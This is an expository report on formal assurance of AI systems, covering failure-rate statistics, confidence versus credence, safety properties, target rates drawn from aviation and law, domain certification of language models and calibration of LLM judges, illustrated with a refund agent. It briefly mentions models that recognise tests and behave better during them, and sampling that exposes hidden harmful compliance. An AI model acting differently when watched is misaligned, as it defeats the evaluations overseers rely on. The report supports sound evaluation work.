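# Formal assurance of AI systems: what statistics, metrology and formal verification can guarantee, and with what confidence

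## What a confidence figure for an AI system means

Formal assurance means backing a claim about a system's behaviour with evidence strong enough to justify a number. Engineers have long expected it of aircraft controls, railway signalling and reactor protection. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will avoid certain harmful behaviours or show them only very rarely, with a stated limit such as once in a million demands. A comparable claim for an AI system would be that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can support such a claim for an AI component on its own. In their view, testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, and engineers do not understand the design in enough detail to make up the difference, because the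 component learned its behaviour from examples.

No one can judge whether a confidence figure is right without knowing what it means. People use "confidence" for at least three different things, and a figure that is correct in one sense can be badly wrong in another.

### Why an AI system has a failure rate

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. Some of the text it writes serves as commands, for example to look up an order or send a payment. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) traces many agent failures to this randomness, which enters at every decision point, so the same model sometimes succeeds and sometimes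 fails at the same task under identical conditions.

Operators can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software choose the most probable token every time, but in practice the agent's behavior still varies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load can change the outcome of a run. In one of their two test suites, which simulates customer service, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

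A system of this kind has a failure rate, which is the probability that one use of it, drawn from the conditions of use, violates a stated property. The conditions of use are the inputs, users, tools and settings that the claim covers. The failure rate is the sum, over all possible inputs, of the probability that the input arrives times the probability that the system's output for it violates the property. If 1% of requests concern disputed orders, and an agent mishandles 2% of those and no other requests, its failure rate is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

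For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, only the inputs are random. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a neural network's error on this basis, weighting each wrong answer by how often its input occurs in use. They note that this equals the probability of failure on demand in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. A language model's output can also be random, so testing only its most probable answer can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only the most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with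 74.0% of them.

An agent that always fails on one request in 1,000 can have the same overall failure rate as an agent that fails one time in 1,000 on every request. Repeating an ordinary request thousands of times would expose the second agent's failures but almost certainly miss the first's. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate variation between requests from variation between repeats of the same request. *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models did well on some questions and worse on others, but their results on each question were fairly consistent. On logic puzzles, scores varied less from puzzle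 to puzzle, but results on any single puzzle were more erratic.

### The refund agent

Take an agent that handles one million customer requests a month for a shop and can pay refunds. Its operator would like to claim three properties, a property being a statement about the system's behaviour that is either true or false:

- (a) The agent never pays over $500 without approval.
- (b) Fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its replies are harmful.
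- (c) The agent never deceives a customer.

Property (a) involves an amount and an approval record, and a computer can look up both. Property (b) allows some failures (up to ten harmful replies a month, at one reply per request), but counting them requires a judge, which is a person, rule or model that decides whether an output is a failure. Property (c) is harder to define. If the agent gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a coat, whether that is deception depends on more than the sentence it wrote. It may depend on whether the right deadline was in the agent's instructions, and on what it means for a language model to deceive.

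### Statistics, metrology and proof

Statistics draws conclusions about a whole population from a sample. Here the population is every use of the agent under its conditions of use, and the sample is a set of test cases. Statistical methods don't require knowledge of how the agent works inside, which is a large advantage with neural networks. They do assume that the test cases resemble later use and, in the simplest methods, that the cases are independent of one another. The result is usually an upper bound on the failure rate. No finite sample can establish the "never" in properties (a) and (c).

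Metrologists, who study measurement, first define the measurand, the quantity they want to determine, and then work out how far the instrument's reading may be from it and why. For an AI system, the instrument is a test set together with a judge. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. Small faults in the instrument become serious when failures are rare. With 10,000 answers to each request, as in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of the requests that the model had handled safely every time.

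Formal verification replaces the sample with a mathematical proof that covers every input. It needs a specification, which states the property precisely enough for a machine or a fixed procedure to decide whether it holds. A verification method is sound if its "proved" answers are never wrong, provided its assumptions hold. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, describes some of the limits of proof, since a proof may exist but take an infeasible amount of computation to find. Bensalem and colleagues found that the methods of 2023 were restricted either in the size of the network or in how many of its inputs could vary, so they argued for statistical guarantees.

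### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose the operator draws 3,000 requests at random from the conditions of use, runs the agent once on each, and finds no failure. The usual summary is "95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%". The confidence is 95% because an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 independent tests slightly less than 5% of the time.

The 95% here is a confidence level, which is how often the procedure would give a true bound if the operator repeated the whole test many times with fresh requests. The mathematician Jerzy Neyman built the theory of confidence intervals on this idea in the 1930s. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) distinguish the procedure, which has a 95% success rate, from the one result it produced, which is either true or false. They quote Neyman on whether the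 percentage applies to the particular result once the data are in: "The answer is obviously in the negative."

This distinction changes what an operator may conclude. Suppose 1,000 candidate versions of the refund agent each have a true failure rate of 0.12%. About 27 of them will pass 3,000 tests without a failure, and the claim that their failure rate is "below 0.1%" will be false. The other 973 will each fail at least once, which raises the bound to about 0.16% or more. The bound is therefore correct for about 97% of the versions, so the procedure still meets its stated confidence level. If all 1,000 versions instead had a true failure rate of 0.01%, about 741 would pass without a failure, and the claim would be true of each. The share of clean results that are misleading depends on which systems were tested, and the confidence level contains no information about that.

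Coverage alone is also a weak reason to use a procedure. Morey and colleagues describe a 50% confidence procedure that takes two measurements of an unknown quantity. If the first is larger, the procedure gives a range from minus infinity to plus infinity; otherwise it gives an empty range. The range contains the true value exactly half the time, as it should, but anyone looking at a particular result can see whether it does. The standard bound for a failure rate is much more sensible, but its merit must come from something other than its 95% coverage.

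Few people read these figures as Neyman intended. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, all of them false by the strict reading. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. One statement was that "we can be 95% confident" that the true value lies in the interval, which is close to the usual summary of the 3,000 tests. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, and the strict reading has opponents too. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, argues that the 95% before seeing the data and the "true or false" afterwards are probabilities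 within one model, given different amounts of information. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) treats confidence as a forecast of whether the interval contains the true value, based on whatever the statistician knows. On that view, 95% is a reasonable forecast for somebody who knows only that the operator followed the procedure, but somebody who also knows the history of the 1,000 candidates should forecast a different figure.

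Whichever reading one prefers, a bound of 0.1% is modest for the refund agent, because it allows up to 1,000 failures a month. An agent that fails half as often, 500 times a month, would pass the test without a single failure about 22% of the time. Property (b) needs a bound 100 times tighter.

### From test results to a credence

The operator probably wants a credence, meaning a degree of belief, expressed as a probability, that this agent's failure rate is below 0.1%. Bayesian statistics supplies one, but the operator must first state a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates before any testing. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the test results.

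With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 3,000 tests without a failure give a credence of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰¹, or 95.03%, that the rate is below 0.1%. The coverage calculation uses the exponent 3,000 instead of 3,001 and also gives 95.03%. People probably continue to mistake the confidence level for a credence partly because the two numbers are so close under a uniform prior.

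But this match depends on the choice of prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, compared the priors that statisticians commonly use to represent a lack of information. They found that only two, including the uniform prior, agree with the standard bound for a record with no failures. The Jeffreys prior, also common, puts more weight near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. After the same 3,000 tests, it gives a credence of 98.6% that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and a 95% bound of 0.064%.

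The uniform prior is also implausible. It gives a 50% chance that the refund agent fails more than half the time, and an operator who believed that would be unlikely to test it for release. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a medical case in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The standard 95% bound on the risk is 1.8%. But doctors already knew that the old agent caused such a reaction in 0.15% of patients. With a prior that is centred on that figure and gives a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.75%, the bound after the same 167 patients falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the standard one.

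Prior knowledge can also lower confidence. Suppose an earlier version of the refund agent failed once in 1,000 uses, and its developer says that an update has halved the rate. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), this is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. Kaur calculates how much more probable a test with no failures would be if the claim were true than if the rate had not changed. For 3,000 tests, it would be about 4.5 times more probable. An operator who started at even odds should now be 82% sure of the lower rate. An operator who had seen such promises fail before, and started at nine to one against, should give the lower rate a probability of only one third. With 520 tests, the size of one well-known benchmark, the factor is only 1.3, which should change hardly anyone's opinion.

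Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid about what is already known and avoid priors chosen because they seem cautious. For the refund agent, that means publishing the prior next to the credence, because without the prior a reader cannot tell how much of a 95% credence came from the 3,000 tests.

### Certainty relative to assumptions

A proof gives a different kind of confidence. Suppose a small program, called a payment gate, sits between the refund agent and the bank and refuses any payment over $500 unless it finds an approval on file. An engineer proves that the gate's code does this for every possible request. The proof does not rely on a sample, so it has no confidence level, and it holds for any number of requests. The result is certain if its assumptions are true, including that every payment goes through the gate, that the agent cannot write approvals into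 the file itself, and that the computer executes the code as written. If the agent has a second route to the bank, property (a) is false even though the theorem is still true.

The proof does not give a probability for such a gap, so how likely it is remains a matter of credence. But the uncertainty is now about a short list of facts about ordinary software, which an engineer can inspect one at a time, rather than about the behaviour of a language model. The operator cannot do the same for property (b), because no gate can look up whether a reply is harmful, and has to rely on samples and a judge instead. Neither method can be used yet for property (c), because the operator would first have to write down a rule for deciding which replies count as deception.

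## Stating the claim: the property, the conditions of use and the target rate

Before an operator can test or prove that an agent is "safe" or "honest", somebody has to state a claim that specifies a property, the conditions of use in which it should hold, and a target, which is the highest failure rate the operator will accept. The target is zero for a property that engineers hope to prove, such as the payment limit, and a small number that somebody has to choose for most others.

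### From a payment limit to honesty

The table lists five kinds of property, from the simplest to the most complex. The fraud score comes from a small neural network that the shop might run alongside the agent.

| Kind of property | Example | Does a formal rule exist? | Who decides on violations? | Can one output show a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a tool call | No payment over $500 without approval | Yes | A program that reads the payment log | Yes |
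| Input-output relation over a small region | A fraud score below 0.5 for every order of $20 to $50 returned within 30 days | Yes | A program | Yes, together with its input |
| Output in a category | No harmful replies | Only "what this judge would mark" | A person or model with written guidelines | Usually, together with the conversation so far |
| Harm to a person over a conversation | No customer gets into debt because of the agent | No | Investigators with outside evidence | Rarely |
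| Disposition | The agent is honest | No agreed one | Nobody, without a definition | Only if the judge can tell a lie from a mistake |

An engineer can write the payment limit and the fraud rule in one line of code each. But the fraud rule covers only the inputs it specifies, so a proof about orders of $20 to $50 gives no information about an order of $51.

No such line exists for "harmful". The operator can write guidelines and appoint a judge, but two judges with the same guidelines will sometimes disagree. The operator can therefore test the property "no reply that this judge would mark as harmful", and the judge's errors become part of the measurement.

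A conversation may cause harm that is not visible in any single reply. For example, the agent could recommend one replacement after another to a customer who is short of money, in messages that are all polite and accurate. Whether this harms the customer depends on the customer's finances and on what he or she would have bought anyway, neither of which is in the transcript. The shop could estimate the agent's average effect by comparing customers who used it with similar customers who did not, but this would not identify the conversations in which customers were harmed.

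Honesty is harder still because it is a disposition, which concerns what the agent would do in many situations, including some that never arise. An agent could give a thousand true answers and still be disposed to lie whenever a refund is large enough. A false answer doesn't prove dishonesty either, since an agent that gives the wrong deadline for returning a coat might be lying or mistaken.

### Safety properties in the formal sense

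In computer science, violating a "safety property" need not involve harm. A run of a system is the whole sequence of things it does, which may be endless. Under the standard definition, which Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave in 1985, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing the system does afterwards can undo the violation.

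Property (a), the payment limit, fits this definition. A run that violates it begins with a finite stretch ending in, for example, a $600 payment with no approval on file. The agent has still broken the rule if the customer returns the money the next day. The property fits only because approval must come before payment. If a manager could approve a payment at any later time, nobody could identify a violation from a log, since the approval might still arrive.

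"Every customer eventually gets an answer" has the same difficulty, because however long a customer has waited, an answer could still come. Alpern and Schneider call this a liveness property, meaning that whatever the system has done so far, it can still go on to satisfy the property. Adding a deadline of 24 hours makes it a safety property. Operators usually need some requirement of this sort as well as property (a), because an agent that never pays anybody would satisfy (a).

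Safety properties suit machine checking because a program that reads the log can detect a violation as soon as it occurs, and the payment gate can block the step that would complete one.

Property (b) is not a safety property because it limits a rate. An agent that writes five harmful replies in its first thousand may still have a long-run rate below 1 in 100,000. "At most ten harmful replies in a calendar month" would be a safety property, given a judge to decide which replies are harmful, because the eleventh harmful reply in a month would definitely break the limit.

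Property (c), that the agent never deceives a customer, may concern several runs together rather than each run separately. People want an honest agent, among other things, to give the same answer whether or not somebody is checking. Finding a violation requires comparing two runs, either of which could look faultless alone. Computer scientists call such properties hyperproperties.

The operator can often replace a complex property with a simpler one that covers part of it. For example, "the agent never states a return deadline that differs from the one in the order database" is a safety property that a program can check after extracting the date from the reply. It rules out one form of deception, along with honest mistakes about deadlines, but an agent that satisfies it could still mislead customers about everything else. The operator should therefore publish it as a claim about return deadlines,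 not about honesty.

### Conditions of use

An agent's failure rate depends on the mix of requests it receives, so a claimed rate has no definite meaning unless the conditions of use are stated. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give examples of conditions that testers easily overlook. A program whose counter overflows after 65,535 uses works every time until then and fails on the next use. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for one hour each provides no evidence that any copy can run for two.

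For the refund agent, the corresponding conditions include the length of the conversation, any data kept from earlier conversations, the season, and the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools. A test of single questions is weak evidence about conversations of forty messages.

Whether the claim covers hostile users has to be decided separately, because a random sample of last month's customers doesn't represent someone who tries a thousand wordings until one works. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems that covers natural variation in the inputs but not deliberate attacks. An operator who wants to include attackers has to estimate how often they will come and how well they will adapt, or else make a claim that holds for every possible input.

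Property (b), with its conditions written out, might read: "When customers write in English on the shop's website, in conversations of up to forty messages, and the agent is version 3 with its current instructions and tools, the shop's review panel would mark fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the agent's replies as harmful. The claim does not cover deliberate attacks."

### A target from exposure and severity

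At one million requests a month, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means an average of ten failures a month. At 1,000 requests a month, the same rate means an average of one failure about every eight years.

It is more useful to start from the number of failures the operator could tolerate and calculate the rate from that. Risk is the product of severity and frequency, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, so worse failures need lower rates. Suppose a system gives a million replies a month, and its operator could accept 1,000 rude replies a month, ten harmful ones a month, and one reply in ten years that leads to a serious injury. The targets are then 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 120 million. Bloomfield and Rushby associate 1 in 1,000 with weak assurance, 1 in a million with modest assurance and 1 in a billion with strong assurance, and suggest 1 in a trillion for existential risks. They call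 these allocations speculative, because the right figure depends on how many systems are in use, how people use them and what harm they may do.

One overall figure would hide such differences. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses an app that is claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. An overall failure rate for the refund agent would likewise count a rude reply the same as a dangerous one.

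A target rate also sets only the average number of harmful replies. If harmful replies occur independently and the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the agent will give more than ten in about 42% of months. An operator who wants no more than ten in 95% of months needs a rate of about 1 in 162,000.

The operator can then divide the target among different situations. Levy and Perl propose a "risk budget", in which each situation's failure rate is multiplied by how often the situation arises, and the sum of the results must not exceed the target. Suppose disputed orders make up 1% of requests and the operator allots them half of the target for harmful replies. The agent may then give a harmful reply to 1 in 2,000 disputed orders, but to only about 1 in 198,000 other requests. These limits meet the overall target, but they allow customers with disputed orders to face about a hundred times the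 risk. The operator should therefore set a separate limit for any group of customers who would have reason to object to the average.

### One in a billion for a language model

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, derive a target in a similar way. In their example, a company's language model handles ten requests a second, and the company could tolerate one forbidden response a year. Ten requests a second make 315 million a year, so one failure a year is about three in a billion. They recommend a limit of about one in a billion, which leaves some margin.

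Their method, domain certification, gives a guarantee against off-topic responses that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks. It uses two models. A capable general model L writes the responses. A small guide model G, which its developers train only on text about the intended topic, never sees the prompt. When L proposes a response y to a prompt x, the software compares the probability that L gave to y with the probability that G gives to it. If L's probability is more than 2ᵏᴺ times G's, where N is the length of the response in tokens and k is a setting, the software discards the response and asks L for another. After T rejected attempts it declines to answer. Emde and colleagues prove that the combined system M satisfies

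M(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y).

The proof starts with a single attempt, in which L proposes y with probability L(y | x). If this probability is more than 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), the software rejects y, so the system cannot output it. Otherwise, the system outputs y with probability at most 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). Over T attempts, the probability of outputting y is therefore at most T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). This bound does not depend on the prompt x, so no wording of the prompt can push the probability above it.

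For example, if k = 8, T = 1 and G gives a 15-token off-topic response an average probability of 1 in 1,024 per token, the bound is 2¹²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or about one in a billion. If G gives an on-topic response of the same length an average probability of 1 in 16 per token, the bound is far above 1, so it imposes no restriction.

However, the software also rejects good answers. Emde and colleagues combined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 184-million-parameter guide. Without restrictions, the Llama model correctly answered 73.4% of the questions in a medical benchmark. Limiting the probability of each off-topic response to 1 in 100,000 lowered the score to 66.7%, and a limit of 1 in 10 billion lowered it to 47.7%.

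The guarantee is also weaker than the once-a-year example suggests, because it limits the probability of each forbidden response separately. If there were 1,000 forbidden responses, each with a probability of one in a billion, together they could occur once in a million requests, or 315 times a year for that company. An operator would want a limit on the total probability of all off-topic responses, but nobody can list them all, so Emde and colleagues check the limit for each response in a finite set of examples.

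The guide also doesn't check whether an answer is right. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a terrible one to "How often should I shower?" A refund agent with such a guide would be very unlikely to explain tax fraud, whatever the prompt, but "You have 60 days to return the coat" would probably pass as easily as the correct "You have 30 days". Domain certification makes a proof possible by replacing a category that needs a judge with a formula about probabilities. That formula measures how closely an answer resembles on-topic text, not whether it is true.

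### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation has used the same figure for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), matches the allowed probability of a failure to its severity. A "major" failure, which may cause physical distress or injuries, should have a probability of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is about 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about 1 in 1 billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

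The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde and its aftermath. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. That gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar number from the rule that a catastrophic failure should not occur in the life of an aircraft type, which they put at 100 million to a billion flights.

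The derivation rests on round numbers and an assumed count of failures, and the FAA does not treat the result as sufficient. It also requires that no single failure, however improbable, lead to a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed under these combined rules have had an acceptable record in service.

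Software gets no such figure. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for systems with complex functions, so developers may rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of setting requirements, reviewing the design and checking that it meets them. For software, the FAA accepts DO-178C, a standard whose list of required objectives depends on how severe the consequences of an error could be. Daniels and Tudor cite a warning in DO-178C that nobody should infer a failure rate from the objectives a program has met. Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that numerical limits are possible for very complex systems. Aviation is a good precedent for choosing a limit in public, but a poor one for measuring whether software meets that limit.

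The industrial standard IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends statistical testing of software. Daniels and Tudor object that the probability of success changes with the software's stored data and surroundings, and that a program is either right or wrong in given circumstances. Their first objection applies fully to the refund agent. The second is weaker in that case because a language model can answer the same request correctly one time and incorrectly another.

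The number of failures also depends on how often a system is used. For safety functions that rarely have to act, the highest integrity level in IEC 61508 allows between 1 failure in 100,000 demands and 1 in 10,000. An emergency shutdown that has to act once a year and fails once in 100,000 demands would fail on average once in 100,000 years. At the same rate per request, the refund agent would fail on average ten times a month. At one failure in a billion requests, it would fail about once in 83 years.

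### What the law requires, and who should choose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have numerical limits but does not specify them. Under *Article 9*, providers must test each system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. It also directs the European Commission to encourage better measurement methods, with help from metrology authorities.

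The amendment of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of these requirements. It lets the Commission limit how they apply to certain products where other EU law already gives equal protection. It also postpones them, according to the Institute's *Article 15*, to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under either category. The state laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of the most powerful models, not to a shop that uses one.

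Technical standards will probably not set a target rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy, still in preparation, to prescribe procedures and let providers choose an acceptable level, subject to later review by the authorities. Levy and Perl find no figure in China's rules or in the US federal government's voluntary framework either. They want a public authority to fix the acceptable failure probability before any testing, as governments do with speed limits, and they separate that decision from the statistical work of checking whether a system complies.

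Providers know their systems and their exposure better than an authority does, and a single target rate for all uses would make no sense because exposure varies so widely. But a provider also has an interest in choosing a rate that its product already meets, and the harm may fall on other people, who may judge it by a different standard from the engineers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there are involved in about 3,200.

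Who sets the target rate could reasonably depend on who bears the loss. If the refund agent pays out too much, the shop loses its own money, so it can set its own limit. If replies could injure customers, a public authority should set the tolerable amount of harm, for example as injuries per million customers a year. The operator should then convert that amount into a failure rate using its own volume of requests. In both cases the operator should record the figure before testing. Otherwise it could run 3,000 tests without a failure, obtain an upper bound of 0.1%, and then claim that 0.1% had been its target.

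## Measuring with a known error

A test without failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate only if the judge would have recognised a failure. If the judge misses half of all harmful replies, the refund agent's 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.2% instead of the usual 0.1%. A judge that raises false alarms can make a safe agent look dangerous. Metrologists have the same problem with every thermometer and scale, and their way of handling it carries over to AI tests fairly well.

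### What metrology asks of a measurement

*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) gives the example of a length reported as 50.00 ± 0.02 mm. To report a result like this, an engineer first defines the measurand, perhaps as the length of one edge of a part at 20 °C. The engineer then calibrates the instrument by comparing its readings with a reference of known value. The reference should be traceable, meaning that an unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a recognised standard such as the metre. Finally, the engineer works out the uncertainty, here 0.02 mm.

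A measurement's error is the gap between the reading and the true value. Nobody knows the error exactly, because nobody knows the true value. The measurement's uncertainty describes how large the error could reasonably be. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not systematic error, such as that of a scale that always reads five grams too high.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

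*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes what can happen without a defined measurand. It studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand and must get a confirmation before placing an order. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The language model that judged the conversations wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220. Its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. These scores did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A pass was therefore almost no evidence of the quality of the service.

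A test is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, and reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. A test that passes every system is perfectly reliable but not valid. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI benchmarks often lack validity for the questions people care about, because they mostly score single answers to fixed questions, while a system's effects depend on how people use it. Validity is weakened further when a model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

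For property (b), the measurand should specify that the shop's review panel reads the whole conversation, because the ordering agent's judge was weakest on defects that span several messages. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Nobody can tell from the agent's last reply alone whether it handled this safely.

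### Calibrating the judge

To calibrate a judge, the operator gives it replies for which people have already established the right verdict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this with 12 language models and 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, the harshest and the most lenient model differed by 219 points. Yet by correlation, the usual measure of agreement, all 12 matched the human marks about equally well (0.47 to 0.56). Marking every essay 100 points too low does not change a judge's correlation, so correlation cannot reveal this kind of error. Asking the same model several times and averaging its marks made them more stable but no more accurate.

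Replacing one version of a judge model with the next also shifted the marks by up to 133 points, which a school would have seen as a sudden decline in its students' writing. Calibration against human marks reduced that false decline to 0.1 points. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli examined. The refund agent's operator should therefore record the exact version of the judge and keep a fixed set of replies for re-marking.

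The human verdicts need checking too. In a pilot evaluation of three AI applications, NIST (2025) asked annotators whether each application had broken its rules about what to reveal or withhold. Before calibration, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In the smaller calibrated set, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Yes made up 29% of the definite answers in the first set and 18% in the second, although some of that difference may come from which conversations the second set included.

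### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The flags in a test are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

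observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models.

Suppose the operator tests the refund agent on 10,000 requests and the judge flags 130 replies, or 1.3%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the estimated failure rate is 0.003 / 0.94, or 0.32%, and about 100 of the 130 flags are false alarms. If the specificity is 98.7%, only 0.3 percentage points lower, the estimate falls to zero and all the flags are false alarms. With an even lower specificity, the formula gives a negative rate.

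The correction works much better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that judged whether paired comments on scientific papers were similar. The model's specificity, estimated from 94 dissimilar pairs, was 96.8%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. That much uncertainty would be tolerable if 30% of the pairs were similar, but it would make the correction useless if only 0.3% were.

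At the other extreme, if a judge flags nothing and has a specificity of 100%, the formula gives a true rate of zero whether the judge catches 95% of failures or 5%. Zhang and colleagues got this result for the 100 conversations with 23 defects. They estimate that where the gate does flag some conversations, the true number of problems is three to six times higher.

The formula also requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration as in the test. Lee and colleagues show that failures can then be more common in the calibration set than in the test, so the operator can stock the set with harmful replies instead of waiting for the agent to produce them. However, replies written to be harmful may be easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes.

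The judge needs to be recalibrated for each new version of the agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the quantity J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On a set of biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one model's calibration for both can produce a confident estimate that the better model is worse, as it did in Fiedler's case study. Any mismatch in the calibration is divided by J, so a judge with a low J magnifies it.

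### An uncertainty budget

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, usually called the GUM, is the international rulebook for combining sources of doubt. It expresses each source as a standard uncertainty, which corresponds to one standard deviation. A Type A evaluation derives this figure statistically from repeated measurements. A Type B evaluation uses other information, such as a calibration certificate, earlier data or expert judgement. For independent sources, the combined uncertainty is

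u = √[(c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + …],

where each u is a standard uncertainty and each c, the sensitivity coefficient, is the change in the result when that input changes by one unit. (It has nothing to do with the judge's sensitivity.) If the sources are correlated, as Piano notes, the formula needs extra terms.

In the refund example, a change of one point in the observed rate or in the specificity changes the corrected rate by about 1.06 points. A change of one point in the judge's sensitivity changes it by only 0.003 points. Nearly all the uncertainty about the judge therefore comes from its specificity. Suppose the operator calibrated the judge on 1,100 harmless replies, of which it flagged 11, and 100 harmful ones, of which it flagged 95. The specificity then has a standard uncertainty of √(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,100), or 0.30 points, and the budget looks like this:

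| Source of doubt | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (percentage points) | Share of the squared total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (10,000 test replies) | Type A | 0.12 | 9% |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Type A | 0.32 | 65% |
| Wording of the judge's instructions | Type B, from a trial of several wordings on an earlier version | 0.20 | 26% |
| Total | | 0.40 | 100% |

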